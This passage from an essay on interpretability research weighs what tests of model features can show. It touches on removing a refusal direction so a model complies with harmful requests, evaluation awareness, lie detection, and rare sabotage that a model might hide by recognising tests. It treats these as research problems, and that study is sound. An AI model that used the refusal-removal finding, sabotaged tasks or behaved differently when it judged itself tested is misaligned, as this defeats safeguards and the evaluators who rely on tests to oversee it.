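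- **Association:** activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable there.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a causal claim under the conditions tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, a certain change would have made the model refuse. This concerns one case, and says nothing about other prompts without further assumptions.

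The DeepMind team also uses refusal as an example. If a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. The team counts this as a successful test of understanding. For Joshi and colleagues, such a result shows that the intervention works on the tested prompts, but not that the direction is the only mechanism for refusal or that it will behave the same way under a new jailbreak. Both descriptions are fair, but the difference matters when a company wants to rely on the direction for untested prompts.

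More testing may not show what a feature represents. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, can look and weigh the same. Weighing them repeatedly would not tell them apart, but bringing a magnet near them would. Similarly, if tone and topic always change together in a dataset, no amount of that data can show which of them a feature represents. Researchers need examples in which one changes without the other.

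### Can success on a proxy task replace faithfulness?

This question is easy to answer when the task is the whole purpose, as it is for a detector of harmful requests. It is harder when people use success on a task as evidence that they have understood the model, or that a method will work where they haven't tested it.

How much a success should persuade them depends on how often an unfaithful feature would also have succeeded:

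odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | unfaithful)

Suppose a feature is equally likely to be faithful or not. If 95% of faithful features and 80% of unfaithful ones would pass a test, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness only from 50% to 54%. Now suppose researchers change the data so that the usual correlations no longer hold, and 90% of faithful features pass but only 20% of unfaithful ones. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to 82%. The harder test is far more informative, even though faithful features fail it slightly more often.

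Tests under distribution shift are valuable for this reason, as long as the shift breaks the correlation that matters. Misuse probes that looked nearly perfect on one set of unfamiliar prompts could still fail on very long ones. The task should therefore resemble the eventual use as closely as possible, including input length and people's attempts to get past the system.

Strong baselines, such as a random vector of the same size, help rule out less interesting reasons for success. The DeepMind team notes that Sonnet 4.5's vector for evaluation awareness might have contained some concept of misbehaviour, and so caused the misalignment it seemed to uncover, though the team doubts that this happened. Comparing it with a random vector would not exclude this possibility. A better comparison would use vectors that contain similar concepts of misbehaviour but are unrelated to tests.

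If a method succeeds on a realistic task, against strong baselines and under a relevant shift in conditions, that success can reasonably substitute for a full account of the mechanism within the range tested, but only if researchers know the right answers. To score a lie detector, they need examples they know to be lies, and the easiest to identify are those in which the model writes that it should lie. A detector could score perfectly on these and miss every lie the model didn't announce. Google DeepMind uses this example to warn against optimising a proxy too hard, and says it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until there are better examples. Researchers know the right answers for lies they plant, but these may be easier to detect than natural ones.

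Testing can miss rare failures even when the right answers are known. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of including no sabotage. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks, representative of real use, without a failure. Even that result would prove little if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

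A faithful explanation could help researchers choose which inputs to try here, just as the GPT-2 name circuit led researchers to try repeating both names. Choosing a name is much simpler than deciding to sabotage a task, but ambitious researchers would similarly need to predict when a large model will fail before anyone has seen it do so.
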